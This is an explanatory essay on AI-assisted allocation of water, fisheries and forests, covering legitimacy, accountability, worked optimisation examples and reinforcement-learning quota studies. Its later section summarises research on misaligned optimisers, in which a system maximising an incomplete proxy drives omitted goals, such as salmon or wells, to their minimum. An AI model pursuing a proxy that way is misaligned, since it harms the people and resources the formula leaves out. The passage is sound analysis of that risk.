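# AI-assisted allocation of public natural resources: specifying its values and holding it to account

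## What is being allocated, and what makes an allocation legitimate

A public natural resource is a natural good, such as river water, fish stocks or public land, that a government holds or regulates on behalf of the public. There is rarely enough for everyone who wants some, so governments allocate it by deciding who may take how much, when, and on what conditions. In AI-assisted allocation, optimisation, simulation or machine learning proposes, ranks or sets the shares that users receive. Optimisation searches for the option that scores best on a stated formula. Simulation models a river or forest in software to estimate how a decision would affect it, and machine learning fits a model to past data to predict new cases.

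Governments allocated these resources long before they had computers, and they still mostly use the older rules. In much of the western United States, whoever first put a stream's water to use keeps the first claim on it, and in a drought the newest users lose their water first. Fisheries regulators often set an annual catch limit and divide it into quotas, commonly in proportion to each boat's past catch. Where use requires a permit, an official approves or refuses each applicant. The US Forest Service auctions standing timber. Wildlife agencies in many American states hold lotteries for hunting tags. States or countries that share a river negotiate over its water, as the seven Colorado River basin states have done for a century.

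Each of these rules favours somebody. Seniority protects people who built farms and towns around a water right, whatever the merits of the original claim. An auction favours those who can pay. A lottery takes no account of wealth or need, and negotiation favours the party that has the least to lose by walking away. None of these rules requires anybody to write down in full what the public wants from the resource.

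### The public trust

In some legal systems, the public trust doctrine makes the state a trustee that must look after certain of these goods for its citizens, so it may not dispose of them as it likes. Pennsylvania voters added this idea to the state constitution in 1971 by nearly four to one, as Justice Donohue (2017) recounted in *Pennsylvania Environmental Defense Foundation v Commonwealth*. The amendment makes the state's "public natural resources" the common property of everyone, including future generations. The legal scholar Dernbach (2026) argues in *Public Natural Resources, Common Property, and the Public Trust Doctrine* that the term covers air, water, fish and wildlife as well as state forests and the beds of navigable waters. On Dernbach's reading, common property helps keep these resources open to everyone regardless of income or social status.

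The doctrine also constrains existing users. In *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court* (1983), environmental groups challenged Los Angeles over the water it was diverting from the streams that feed Mono Lake, a salt lake in eastern California. The city relied on rights that the state water board had granted it. *The Mono Lake Problem And The Public Trust Solution* quotes the California Supreme Court's holding that the state nevertheless has an "affirmative duty to take the public trust into account" when it plans and allocates water. According to the commentary *Water law*, this means that nobody can acquire a permanent right to a diversion that injures the trust, and that any member of the public can challenge such a diversion in court. But the duty to protect the lake holds only "whenever feasible", and the court acknowledged both the city's need for water and the cost of cutting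 it off. The doctrine therefore establishes for whom the state holds the water and who may sue, but not how much water a lake should get when a city wants it.

### How much the machine decides

Software can assist with allocation at three levels. At the lowest, it informs officials through forecasts, maps or answers to questions, and they work out the shares themselves. At the second, it proposes an allocation by ranking options or calculating a share, which an official can accept or change. At the highest, it sets the shares, and water is released or a permit is issued without a person approving the individual case.

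WaterCopilot, a virtual assistant for the Limpopo River basin in southern Africa, is a clear case of informing. The International Water Management Institute and Microsoft Research developed it because the basin's data were fragmented and hard to access (Vickneswaran, Garcia Andarcia and colleagues, 2026, *WaterCopilot*). According to WaterTech Online's *AI-powered tools to manage water in Africa*, the institute and the basin's joint commission have rolled it out in Botswana, Mozambique, South Africa and Zimbabwe, together with a digital twin, an interactive software replica of the basin.

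Many schemes are harder to classify, partly because governments announce them in broader terms than they build them. In Kazakhstan, for example, Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov announced an AI water management project on 2 February 2026, to launch on 1 May. The Astana Times reported that officials expected it to improve monitoring, forecasting and the "efficient distribution of water resources". Qazinform's *Kazakhstan to launch AI-based project in water resources management* named three ministries that would carry it out. Distribution is allocation, so the project as announced was a plan for AI to help decide who gets water.

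Since then, officials have mostly described a better way of counting water. Муканов (2026), in *Время считать воду*, reported that at a press conference in June the vice-minister for water, Aslan Abdraimov, called the National Water Resources Information System, the centre of the reform, "in simple words" a database. AI was mentioned at the same event as a way to analyse satellite images and detect losses, and Mail.ru's *Спутники и ИИ* quotes Abdraimov describing AI in satellite monitoring as a promising direction. The database was in full operation by 8 September, when Trend published *Kazakhstan launches National Water Resources Information System*, and it holds records on more than 23,000 water bodies. By 29 October five reservoirs had digital twins, and the government planned to extend digitalisation to all reservoirs by the end of 2027, according to Брынюк (2026), in *От “умных” ферм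 до электронных накладных*. None of these reports mentions the launch that Bektenov had ordered for May. Perhaps it happened quietly, or perhaps the ministry considers the database to be that launch. Either way, it makes sense to start with the data, since President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev had complained in a speech a year earlier that the authorities lacked accurate data on how much water there was, as covered in The Astana Times' *Tokayev Calls for Unified Digital Water Platform to Address Resource Challenges*.

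One Kazakh system comes closer to allocation. According to Satubaldina (2026), in *Kazakhstan Expands Digital Water Management as Pressure on Resources Grows*, the ministry is piloting an Early Water Demand Forecasting System that lets farmers apply for irrigation water and sign contracts electronically, and that also handles the allocation of supply limits. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan digitizes over 23,000 water facilities under new national system* mentions "automated calculations of water resources" and more than 29,000 agreements with agricultural producers since the start of the year. Neither article explains how applications are cut when farmers ask for more water than the canals can carry. The service is just an electronic form if officials decide the cuts, but if a formula does, it proposes shares and perhaps sets them.

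The large decisions remain with people. Kazakhstan's government approves yearly limits on water use, which total 696.4 million cubic metres for five of the country's basins in 2026, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Significant Volumes of Meltwater Released into Limans and Lake Systems*. Under the 2025 Water Code, basin plans are to set priorities. Шедин (2026), in *Водохозяйственный комплекс*, reports that officials are completing eight of these plans this year, and that the code also introduces an "ecological flow", the minimum volume that rivers, lakes and seas need to stay in a stable condition.

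Thailand has gone further in putting equipment in the field, though only the simpler part is running. The Nation Thailand reports that the Royal Irrigation Department has been testing 20 units of Paditch, an automatic gate at the edge of a rice field, since 2024. A sensor reads the water level in the field, and the gate closes once the water reaches a preset height. Farmers can also open and close it by phone. In Lampang province, ten gates stand along a single ditch where farmers at the head used to take more water than they needed while those at the far end waited. The department says the wait has fallen from four or five days to one.

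That figure is believable, because a gate that shuts when a field is full lets the water run on. The department's claims about harvests deserve more caution. It reports that yields rose from 400–500 kilograms per rai (1,600 square metres) to 600–800 in Lampang, and from 700–800 to 1,000–1,200 in Kalasin. The department's own numbers cover ten gates in each province, with no comparison to neighbouring fields in the same seasons. The Kalasin gates are also in an area of land consolidation, which the department credits with better water delivery.

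By the definition above, a Paditch gate on its own is not AI-assisted allocation. It sets a share automatically by comparing a sensor reading with a number that a person chose. The department plans to make AI the "brain" of the system and the gates its "arms and legs". If it carries out that plan, software will choose the number as well, and Thailand will have a system of the highest degree, which it does not yet have.

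Another Thai system, iWASAM, already proposes how much water each canal should get. Post Today's *iWASAM’ นวัตกรรมอัจฉริยะ พลิกโฉมการจัดการน้ำไทย* (2026), a promotional article, traces it back to WASAM, a program that consultants wrote for the irrigation department in 1984–85 to manage a scheme of over 5,000 square kilometres, which was too complex to calculate by hand. WASAM and its successor never spread far, partly because staff had to survey crops and water levels every week to supply the data. iWASAM, which researchers first tried out in Kamphaeng Phet province, uses satellite images instead. The software converts the greenness of the crops into a coefficient for how much water they use, then combines that with weather data to calculate how much each canal needs, with a forecast seven days ahead. Irrigation officials receive the figures every morning and release water accordingly. AI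 is still only planned here too, and remote control of the gates is in development.

A system that only proposes allocations can in effect set them, because an official who receives figures for a hundred canals each morning, and has neither the time nor the data to question them, will probably pass them on unchanged. Whether iWASAM proposes or in effect decides therefore depends on how often officials depart from its figures, which Post Today does not report. The role of Kyrgyzstan's new irrigation platform is also unclear. 24.kg's *Digital water accounting* credits it with "automated water supply planning", which could describe any of the three degrees.

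### What legitimacy is

A public decision is legitimate when the people who made it had the right to make it in the way they did, and so it binds everyone, including those who lose by it. We need the concept because of those who lose. Farmers who get water seldom ask what right the department had to allocate it, but a farmer whose crop dies will ask, and the fact that a model calculated the allocation does not by itself answer the question.

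Legality is only part of what makes an allocation legitimate. Los Angeles held its water rights from the proper authority under California's water rights law, but the court found that this did not settle whether the diversions could continue as before. A legislature can also lawfully give an agency a power without any guidance on how to use it, and a decision the agency then makes may break no statute but still rest on nobody's considered judgement.

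Perceived legitimacy, by contrast, is people's belief that a decision or decision-maker is legitimate, which researchers measure in surveys and experiments. It matters in practice because irrigators who think a rule is unfair will find ways around it. But people can be mistaken about legitimacy. They may trust a system that nobody has checked, or reject a fair decision because it went against them. A survey that finds high trust in an allocation system is therefore evidence of what the public believes, and only indirectly evidence about the system itself.

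Good outcomes are not enough to make an allocation legitimate either, although this is more contested. If the Thai harvest figures hold up, they would show that the gates work, and a farmer at the end of the ditch would have good reason to be glad. But that would not settle who was entitled to choose the preset level, or whether the farmers at the head of the ditch, who now take less, had any say in it.

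Political scientists sort these considerations into three kinds of legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union in *Governing in Europe* (1999), distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation and consent, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving citizens' common problems. Vivien Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), added throughput legitimacy, which comes from a competent, open, inclusive and accountable process between the two. For a water allocation, input concerns who chose the goals. Throughput concerns how the agency built the model, what it disclosed and whom it heard. Output concerns whether the water went where it served the public.

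Schmidt also argued that strong output can partly make up for weak input, and the reverse, but that a good process cannot rescue a decision that lacks both. A corrupt or biased process, however, casts doubt on the input and output as well. If she is right, an agency cannot make up for an objective that nobody agreed to by publishing its code, and it can undermine a good mandate by using a careless model. Schmidt does not specify how much output is needed to offset a given lack of input, and theories of when a public body may delegate a decision disagree on this question.

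### Who answers to whom

Accountability belongs mostly to the throughput side of legitimacy. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor might be a water board, and the forum a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, from an order to decide again to the loss of office.

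Accountability is weakened if any one of its parts is missing. An agency that publishes its model is transparent but not accountable if its critics can do nothing about what they find there. After the Mono Lake ruling, California had all the parts for water: a state agency with a duty, a court as the forum, a standard to judge by, and a right for any member of the public to start the process.

Accountability in an allocation means that the body that sets the shares answers to the people who live with them. Penalties for water users serve a different purpose. Kazakhstan's government reports 99 administrative fines in part of 2026, totalling 41 million tenge, under a campaign against the black market in water. Those fines make people who take or trade water answer to the state. The press accounts of the Kazakh demand-forecasting service and of the Thai systems describe contracts, payments,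 apps and alerts, but none mentions a way for a farmer to contest a calculated figure. General administrative law may provide one, but the omission is still telling because these accounts show which features officials choose to advertise.

### The two problems

The first problem is that an optimiser needs an objective, and the public has not agreed on one. Negotiators can sign a deal for opposite reasons, and a constitution can require the state to conserve its resources "for the benefit of all the people" without setting an order of priority among them. Neither gives an optimiser enough to work from, so somebody has to supply an objective function, the formula whose value it tries to maximise or minimise, and constraints, the conditions that every allocation must meet.

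The Thai case shows that a reasonable-sounding goal can leave out how to share a shortage. The irrigation official Sarayut Ngootip told The Nation Thailand that the aim is to manage water by "the actual needs of each area" instead of by what is available. He estimates that only about 30 of every 100 units released from a dam reach farmers, and few people would object to reducing that loss. But in a dry year the needs add up to more than the supply, and "according to need" does not specify whose need the software should leave unmet. Post Today reports that the department and its researchers are working on a calculation of how many baht each cubic metre of water earns, which would provide a way to choose. An optimiser that maximised this figure would send water to the most valuable crop, which may well belong to the richest farmer. The article does not mention anyone proposing such a rule for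 Thailand, but the figure would be convenient to maximise once it was in the system.

Researchers who build allocation algorithms have often neglected this choice. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 75 papers on dividing scarce goods among individuals, most of them in healthcare and none in natural resources. Some algorithms prioritized the most vulnerable people, others those likely to have the best outcomes, and others aimed to cut waiting times or costs. Only about a third of the papers considered ethical issues in choosing the goal. The review's findings may not apply to rivers and fisheries, where the users are often whole districts or industries, but the same techniques are used there and choosing a goal is no easier.

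The second problem is that a person or an agency must answer for what the software does. Software cannot be the actor in Bovens's sense because, although it may print out reasons, it has no office to lose and no budget to cut. In practice, many parties contribute to a single figure. The figure that an irrigation official sees in iWASAM on a given morning depends on an Australian satellite platform, the Thai weather service's forecasts, sensors in the canals and a formula from university researchers. If a canal runs dry because the figure was too low, the people responsible for each input can blame one another, and the official can blame the software.

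Each problem makes the other worse. A court or auditor examining a disputed share needs a standard to judge it against. If no public body ever settled what the allocation was for, the only standard available is the formula in the software, and the share will nearly always be correct by that formula.

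## How an optimiser turns an objective into an allocation

Before an optimiser can run, somebody has to describe the allocation in numbers. Suppose a district has 100 units of water for the season to share among a city, a group of farms and the river. The city values each unit at 5 and can use at most 30. The farms value each unit at 2 and can use at most 80. Nobody has put a value on water that stays in the river, so its value in the calculation is zero.

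The decision variables are the quantities the optimiser may choose, which here are the three shares. The objective function gives every possible allocation a score:

score = 5 × city + 2 × farms + 0 × river

The three shares must add up to 100, the city's cannot exceed 30, the farms' cannot exceed 80, and no share can be negative. The solution is the highest-scoring allocation that meets all these constraints.

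The best allocation is easy to find by hand. A unit adds the most to the score when it goes to the city, so the city gets its full 30 units, which add 150. The remaining 70 go to the farms and add 140. The river gets nothing, and the total is 290. No other allocation scores higher, because moving a unit from the city to the farms lowers the score by 3 and moving one from the farms to the river lowers it by 2.

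The river gets nothing because the formula gives it a weight of zero, but in a wet year the district might not notice the omission. With 130 units available, the city and the farms would take the 110 they can use, and the river would still get the other 20. The river runs dry only when water is short, which is also when the district most needs help sharing it.

### Adding a floor for the river

Suppose a law now requires the district to leave at least 20 units in the river. The district can add this as a constraint, and the best allocation becomes 30 for the city, 50 for the farms and 20 for the river, with a score of 250. A constraint holds however much it lowers the score, so the river would keep its 20 units even if the farms valued water at 400 a unit.

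The district could instead include the river in the objective function by giving its water a value above zero. But in a formula this simple, no value reliably gives the river a share of 20. At any value below 2, the river still gets nothing. Between 2 and 5, it gets all 70 of the farms' units, and above 5 it gets the city's as well. To give the river a moderate share, the district needs either a floor or a more complicated formula in which each extra unit in the river counts for less than the one before.

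The floor's 20 units lowered the best possible score from 290 to 250, or by 2 per unit. This rate is the floor's shadow price, the amount by which the best score changes when the constraint moves by one unit. Every constraint has one. The city's limit of 30 has a shadow price of 3, because raising it by one unit would move a unit of water from the farms, where it adds 2 to the score, to the city, where it adds 5. The farms' limit of 80 has a shadow price of zero because the farms never reach it. A shadow price holds only over a certain range. Once the floor reaches 70, the farms have no water left, so each further unit comes from the city and lowers the score by 5.

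The shadow price of 2 reflects what a unit of water is worth to the farms, not what it is worth in the river. If crop prices doubled and the farms valued water at 4, the shadow price would double too, although nothing about the river had changed. It measures what the other users give up for the river, so the district needs another source to judge whether the river is worth it. If the legislature knew the shadow price and still chose a floor of 20, it presumably judged those units to be worth at least 2 each, but we can't infer this if it never saw the price. An official who reports that the floor "costs 40" is correct, but because the formula gives the river no value, every possible floor will look like a pure loss.

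### Linear programming

The district's problem is a linear program, because the objective and all the constraints multiply the shares by fixed numbers and add up the results. The modeller enters those numbers and the limits. The allocations that meet the constraints form a shape with flat sides, and the highest score always occurs at one of its corners. The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, starts at one corner and keeps moving to a neighbouring corner with a better score until no neighbour is better. The output is the set of shares, the score and a shadow price for each constraint.

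A real program works the same way but may have thousands of variables, such as one for each canal in each week. Linear programming is unusually easy to check. The solver can prove that no permitted allocation scores higher, and anybody with the same numbers can rerun the program and get the same best score. The trade-off is a crude description of what people want. In the example, the city's thirtieth unit counts for as much as its first, although people drink the first and may water lawns with the thirtieth. Modellers can partly correct this by dividing a user's demand into blocks and giving each block its own value.

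### Evolutionary search and the Pareto set

Using a single score requires the modeller to decide in advance how much crop production a given amount of river water is worth. Multi-objective evolutionary search lets the modeller postpone that decision. The modeller supplies the decision variables, a simulator and two or more objectives, each in its own units. The software first simulates a set of random options. It discards those that others beat, then combines and slightly alters the rest to make new ones. After many rounds, it returns an approximation of the Pareto set, the options that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another.

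In the district, the two objectives could be the economic score and the water left in the river. Giving 20 units to the city, 60 to the farms and 20 to the river scores 220. This option is not in the Pareto set, because giving 30 to the city and 50 to the farms leaves the river just as much water and scores 250. The Pareto set contains the original solution, which leaves the river dry, the option of leaving all 100 units in the river, which scores zero, and many compromises between the two.

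The search discards wasteful options, but the public body still has to choose among the rest. The list shows what the body would give up with each choice, which a single best answer would have hidden. But it doesn't show how the options perform on goals the modeller never entered. If the district tracks only total farm output and river flow, two options that look identical in the list could affect small farms very differently. Unlike linear programming, the search also gives no proof that it has found the best options. However, it works with almost any simulator, however irregular, so it suits problems such as finding operating rules for the Colorado River's reservoirs in simulated futures.

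### Reinforcement learning and fishing quotas

A fishery manager sets a quota every year, and this year's catch affects how many fish there will be in later years. Reinforcement learning is a method for making repeated decisions of this kind. It produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on what the manager can observe.

The developers supply a simulator, the permitted actions and a reward, a number the simulator returns after each action. The total reward serves as the objective function. Training usually starts with a policy that acts more or less at random. The software runs the policy in the simulator, records which rewards followed which actions, and adjusts the policy to make the more rewarding actions more likely. It repeats this up to millions of times. The trained policy is usually a neural network, a formula with thousands or more adjustable numbers.

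*Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (2022) describes a very simple fishery of this type. The action is the quota, the simulator outputs the number of fish, and the reward is the harvest. The reward gives fish in the sea no value of their own, just as the district's formula gives none to the river's water. A policy trained on this reward leaves fish in the sea only because they will breed and add to later harvests.

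*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (2021), from Carl Boettiger's group at Berkeley, first tests the method on a simple fishery whose best policy was already known mathematically. That policy allows no fishing while the stock is below a target, and takes the whole surplus at once when the stock is above it. The learned quotas came close to this policy but tended to be slightly too low, especially when fish were plentiful. The paper also compares learned quotas with the recorded harvests of a declining fishery. The learned policy would have set much lower quotas in every year and would eventually have closed the fishery until the stock recovered, though nobody can observe how the real fish would have responded.

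*Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder test on a simulated population of walleye. Alberta manages this freshwater fish in about 30 lakes through a licence lottery and a limit on the total catch. The simulated population has 20 age classes, and in about one year in forty it produces 10 to 30 times the usual number of young fish, as real walleye stocks occasionally do. Each year a simulated survey estimates the total weight of the fish, with some error, and the policy sets the fraction to catch. One version of the neural network also received the average weight of a fish, which helps to distinguish many small fish from a few large ones.

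The researchers trained the networks separately for three objectives. The first was the total catch. The second was the sum of each year's catch raised to the power 0.6, which makes steady catches count for more than rare enormous ones. The third counted only trophy fish, those more than ten years old. They compared the networks with two simpler rules. One takes the same fraction of the stock every year. The other, a precautionary rule that the Canadian government recommends, forbids fishing when the stock is below one level and lets fishing increase gradually as the stock rises to a second level. They tested the precautionary rule with conventional settings and with settings that a computer search had tuned to each objective. They then ran every rule through 500 simulations of 1,000 years each.

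| Rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fraction every year | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Precautionary rule, conventional settings | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Precautionary rule, tuned | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Neural network, total weight only | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Neural network, total and average weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

These average scores from Montealegre-Mora and colleagues are comparable only within a column. On total catch, reinforcement learning was no better than the tuned precautionary rule. The 3-point gap is tiny beside the variation between runs, which was about 25. Tuning mattered more, raising the precautionary rule's score from 229 to 253. For an agency with this objective, the tuned rule is probably the better choice because it consists of three numbers that an angler can read, while each network has a few thousand.

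On trophy fish, the network with both measurements scored about 30 per cent more than the best alternative. The network with only the total weight gained nothing, so the improvement depended on the extra measurement. None of the simple rules received that measurement, and one that used it might have closed part of the gap. The baselines could also have been stronger. The tuned precautionary rule scored less than the constant fraction, although it can approximate a constant fraction if both of its stock levels are close to zero, so the search for its settings apparently missed better ones.

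The trophy policy also shows how literally an optimiser follows its objective. The policy closes the fishery between short bursts of harvest. After a huge generation appears, it waits until those fish are large, then takes up to about three quarters of the catchable stock in one burst. Anglers might well object to years without fishing, but the trophy objective doesn't include steady access, so the closures don't lower the policy's score.

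For total catch the problem is almost the opposite, because very different policies can achieve nearly the same high catch in the long run. Some fish at a steady rate and others in pulses. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues see this as an opportunity for managers to pursue other goals while giving up little catch, even where the law requires them to maximise yield. They are right, provided somebody looks for the alternatives. If an agency trains one network and adopts it, the details of the training, not an official, will determine whether it gets steady fishing or pulses.

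The team chose the three objectives itself and acknowledges that defining objectives for a real fishery normally involves the people with a stake in it. It tested the policies only in simulation.

### CAPTAIN and the choice of protected areas

Conservation planners must choose which places to protect on a limited budget. Marxan, an established planning program, computes one set of sites from a snapshot of the data. Daniele Silvestro and colleagues published CAPTAIN in 2022 as an alternative that chooses sites in stages, so it can adjust later choices as the climate and species' ranges change.

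The original CAPTAIN trained its neural network with evolution strategies. The software makes 32 slightly altered copies of the network, runs each through an entire simulation, and shifts the network towards the copies that scored best. This method improves a single policy for a single score, unlike multi-objective evolutionary search, which has a similar name. Its weakness is that the score is calculated only at the end of the simulation, so it does not show which of the many site choices helped.

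*Beyond Expected Value* (Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2022 study showed a learned policy can substantially outperform Marxan. The paper does not repeat that comparison, but it tests whether a newer training method would improve CAPTAIN, and the result is a reason for caution about comparisons of this kind. The simulator covers 583 marine species around New Zealand, with a budget of 17,000 grid cells to protect. The outcome is the projected number of species in each category of the Red List, the international register of extinction risk. With no protection, 12 species end up endangered and 60 critically endangered.

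The original method, which protected 1,000 cells at a time, reduced these numbers to 4 and 5. The newer method, which Boettiger's group also used for walleye, protected 50 cells at a time and reduced them to 0 and 6. Most of the improvement came from the smaller steps, since the original method reached 0 and 5 when the team retrained it to protect 50 cells at a time. The new method was faster, needing about 19 hours of computing where the old one needed 58. The team trained each version only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

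In another version, the team changed how the software estimates future rewards. Its results were close to those of the retrained original, with no endangered species and 5 critically endangered, but its map of protected cells differed by 48 per cent. The choice of map would matter a great deal to people who fish in those waters, but a count of species by risk category gives them no reason to prefer either one.

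Quintero Ossa and colleagues also tried to make the policy more cautious by training it only on the worst quarter of simulated outcomes. This did not help overall, because the simulator had one climate scenario and only mild disturbances. Its worst outcomes were much like its average ones, so the policy could not learn from them how to prepare for disasters.

The team enforced the protection budget as a hard constraint and kept it out of the reward. This matters for any legal limit. If developers only subtract a penalty from the reward for breaking a limit, training can produce a policy that breaks it whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. The irrigation system in *The irrigation challenges to tackle uncertainty in water resources* avoids this by blocking any action that would exceed the season's water quota. Its developers also trained it in a simulator, which models crop growth.

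CAPTAIN's results in the New Zealand study also come only from simulation, and the 340 steps over which it spends its budget do not correspond to real dates. The team intends such tools to advise decision-makers, because protecting an area involves legal and political steps that the software does not model.

### Predictions that feed the optimiser

The district's 100 units would in practice be a forecast. A predictive model takes past records of rainfall, snow and river flow, adjusts its internal numbers until its estimates match what happened, and then estimates the coming season from the latest data. Its errors affect who gets water, even though it does not choose the allocation. If only 85 units arrive, the optimiser can recalculate and cut the farms from 50 to 35. But if the city and the farms have already taken their 80, the river is left with 5, despite the floor.

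Machine learning has improved these forecasts, according to the review *Machine learning and predictive models for water management* (Torres González and Ceballos Pérez, 2026). Neural networks designed for sequences were especially good at predicting changes over time, and combining machine learning with physical models helped correct systematic errors. But few of the reviewed studies had public code, and most did not adequately cover dams, irrigation and cities. The poor coverage of dams and irrigation is a serious gap here, because people use both to allocate water.

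A predictive model can also replace a slower simulator. In *Machine learning methods to facilitate optimal water allocation and management*, Rohmat used a neural network to imitate a detailed groundwater model of the Lower Arkansas River basin in Colorado. The network's estimates fed a second model that allocated the water according to legal rights. Rohmat then simulated farming practices meant to save water and improve its quality. These practices changed the river's flow so much that some rights holders went short and too little water reached Kansas to satisfy an interstate compact, probably because less water seeped from fields back to the river, where other users depend on it. To design rules for storing water in a reservoir and releasing it, Rohmat used a swarm search, in which many candidate solutions move towards the best ones found so far. In simulation, these rules could deal with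 the shortages.

That finding is relevant to a more ambitious project at Virginia Tech. *AI Model Helps Balance Water Needs For Farms And Semiconductor Growth* (2026), a university release reprinted by Where The Food Comes From, describes a model of competition for water between farms and computer-chip factories in all 50 US states. Feras Batarseh's team combined data on factories, irrigation and water stress. The study's abstract, quoted in Cardinal News' *Tech Briefs* (2026), lists drought risk and falling groundwater among the measures. The model is causal, meaning it is supposed to estimate what would happen if somebody changed one part of the system, such as how a new factory in Arizona would affect irrigation in neighbouring states. It then produces "optimized recommendations for each state".

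The release does not give the objective function behind those recommendations, but it says the model can find strategies that reduce water stress "without sacrificing economic growth", which suggests that growth is either a constraint or a heavily weighted goal. The release offers little evidence of how well the model works, because it mentions simulated scenarios but no comparison with another method or trial by a water agency.

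Batarseh says that the aim is "not choosing between farms and fabrication plants" but supporting both, and that irrigation savings of 10 or 20 per cent would free water for industry. In the Lower Arkansas simulations, however, water-saving practices left other users short of water. An optimiser will also choose between users whenever water is scarce. Suppose a chip factory moves into the original district, where no minimum is reserved for the river. The factory can use 20 units of water, each worth 10 to it. The best allocation becomes 20 for the factory, 30 for the city and 50 for the farms, so all the factory's water comes from the farms. If better irrigation let the farms grow the same crops with those 50 units, they would lose nothing. But the saved water could have stayed in the river instead, and it goes to the factory only because the formula gives it a value there.

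## Turning a public mandate into an objective

Value specification means turning what the public wants or the law requires from an allocation into objectives, weights and constraints that a machine can use. A weight is a number that sets how much one goal or group counts against another. A district that knows a unit of water is worth 5 to its city and 2 to its farms has already done the hardest part of this work, but public agencies start from a statute, and statutes rarely contain such numbers.

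### A statute with five purposes

In the *Multiple-Use Sustained-Yield Act of 1960*, the US Congress directed the Forest Service to manage the national forests for outdoor recreation, range (grazing land), timber, watershed, and wildlife and fish. Congress did not rank these purposes. It told the agency to find the combination that would "best meet the needs of the American people", giving "due consideration" to the relative values of the resources. That combination need not give the greatest dollar return or the greatest output. The agency also had to maintain a "high-level" output in perpetuity without impairing the productivity of the land.

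A forest manager can work with instructions like these, but a programmer needs a formula, and several very different formulas would fit. One could maximise the total dollar value of all five uses, since Congress neither required nor forbade the most lucrative combination. Another could set a target for each use and try to improve whichever was furthest below its target. A third could maximise timber while guaranteeing a minimum of every other use. If old trees stand above a trout stream, the first formula will favour logging them when timber prices are high enough, and the third will favour logging them as long as the forest has enough trout elsewhere.

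Each formula also needs numbers that Congress never supplied. Somebody has to decide whether a week's backpacking counts for more than a week at a campground, and how much soil a hillside can lose before its productivity is impaired. Somebody also has to choose the area over which the uses must balance. If that area is a whole forest, a program can allow one valley to be logged completely and protect the next, which it couldn't do if the uses had to balance within each valley. The Act allows some land to serve fewer than all the uses, but doesn't set the size of the area.

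The Act contains no clause requiring equal treatment of all uses, although the USDA Forest Service, in a history of its first century, describes the Act's purpose as ensuring that they "would be treated equally". Even with such a clause, the programmer would have to choose between giving the five uses equal land, equal budgets or equal weights, and each choice would produce a different forest.

The National Forest Management Act of 1976 added detailed planning requirements, and the agency used a large linear program called FORPLAN to help meet them. Teeguarden (1990), in *National Forest Planning Under RPA/NFMA*, found 30 criteria in the planning law for judging a plan, only three of which could be expressed as quantities. One of the three was the ceiling on timber sales, which is the amount a forest can supply every year forever. Preserving the diversity of tree species was among the other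 27, and Teeguarden thought planners could choose any number of diversity goals, none provably more correct than the rest. A modeller can therefore take the timber limit almost directly from the law but has to choose a number for diversity.

The planners did not fully agree on what the law required of them, either. In *Analytical Tools and Information*, Hoekstra, Alward and colleagues (1990) put the question to 34 national forests and six regional offices. Of the 40 respondents, 28 agreed on a list of seven questions they had to answer, but 20 of those 28 thought they had to answer others as well. The 1976 act also required planners to determine that clearcutting was the optimal method wherever they proposed it, but the officials who wrote the planning regulations left this out, and most planners then seem to have ignored it. A programmer working from the regulations would have had no reason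 to suspect the omission.

### What happens to the goals left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses mathematically what happens to a goal when an optimiser's formula omits it. In the paper's model, a machine changes the world on behalf of one person, who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. For a river, the attributes might be crops, city supply, salmon and the water level in household wells. They compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum below which it can't fall. The machine receives a proxy, here a formula that covers only some of the attributes, and keeps raising the proxy's value as far as it can.

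Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. Suppose the machine has stopped while there are still more salmon than the minimum. It could raise its score by moving a little water from the salmon to the crops, because the formula includes crops but not salmon, so it had not reached a final state. This holds for any optimiser and any choice of omitted attributes.

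The outcome need not be bad, because the person may care very little about the omitted attribute. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. U(s) is the person's utility in a state of the world s, and the state is physically possible when C(s) ≤ 0. The theorem requires that for every level u, the set of possible states with U(s) ≥ u is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. If that is true, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising the proxy will eventually push utility below any given level.

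Diminishing returns are a common reason the condition holds. The first extra tonne of crops is worth a lot and the thousandth very little, while the salmon lost to produce it become more valuable as they become rarer. Early gains can hide the later harm. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a system that recommends online content, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, even though the proxy score keeps improving. Good results in an agency's first few seasons are therefore only weak evidence that later results will be good.

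How much of this carries over to a real river or fishery depends on how far its uses compete for a shared resource. Competition is a realistic assumption in a dry season, since water that evaporates from a field can't also fill a wetland. But some uses help each other. Water that has passed through a turbine can still irrigate farms downstream, and a fishing policy that maximises long-run harvest leaves fish in the sea to breed. An omitted goal then gets some protection for as long as it happens to serve an included one. Seabirds that eat the same fish as the boats catch would get less protection.

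Other assumptions fit natural resources badly. More water in a river is not always better, because rivers flood, though a modeller could instead measure how close the flow is to a healthy level. The machine in the model can also reach any physically possible state, while a reservoir operator controls a few gates and has to respect contracts and court orders. An omitted goal may therefore decline without reaching its minimum. A river's flow also can't fall below zero, so the loss has a limit, although a dead river or an extinct fish stock may still be a severe loss. The first theorem is more useful for natural resources than the second, because it identifies which goals will come under pressure without requiring the loss to be infinite.

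### Statutes as incomplete contracts

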